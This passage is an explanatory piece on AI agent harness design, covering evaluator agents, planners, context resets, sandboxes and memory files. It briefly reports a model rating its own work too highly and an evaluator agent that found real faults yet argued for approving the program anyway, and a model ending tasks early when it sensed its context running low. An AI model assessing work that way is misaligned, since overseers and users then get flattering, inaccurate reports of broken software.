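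The evaluator was useful because the model rated its own work too highly. Even as a separate agent, the evaluator would find a real fault and then give reasons to approve the program anyway. The engineer had to revise its instructions several times, but making a separate critic strict was still easier than getting the generator to criticise its own work.

These gains may shrink as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be running out of context, so Anthropic's harness periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and Anthropic called the resets "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages. The generator worked coherently on a music program for over two hours, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124.

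Some parts of the harness were still needed. An early attempt to simplify it drastically produced worse results, so the engineer removed one part at a time. Without the planner, the model built programs with fewer features. The evaluator was no longer worth using on easier jobs, but in the music program it found that the record button did not record and that the user could not move clips.

In 2023, Sumers and colleagues speculated that a future model might keep its entire memory in a very long context and compare possible actions there. A still stronger model might do all this inside the network, without writing down any steps. CoALA would then describe what the network did rather than the software around it.

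The evidence so far suggests that whether a part of a scaffold is still needed as models improve depends on what it is for. Stages and resets made up for models' poor judgement or bad habits, and better models made them unnecessary. But a model, however capable, still needs software to run its commands and, if its weights are frozen, somewhere to keep what it learns between sessions. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 fits this pattern, because the better set-up worked by preserving the model's earlier reasoning.

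Better models can also make more elaborate scaffolds worthwhile. Anthropic first gave each agent a single sandbox for running code because earlier models could not manage several. It later separated the agent from the sandbox so that one agent could use many. This also cut the typical wait for a first response by about 60%, since the agent no longer had to wait for a sandbox it might not need. In the engineer's view, improved models change which harness designs are useful without reducing their number. Memory files may be the next part to change. If developers solve continual learning, an agent could keep much of its experience in its weights, though a company would probably still want written records that people can read and correct.
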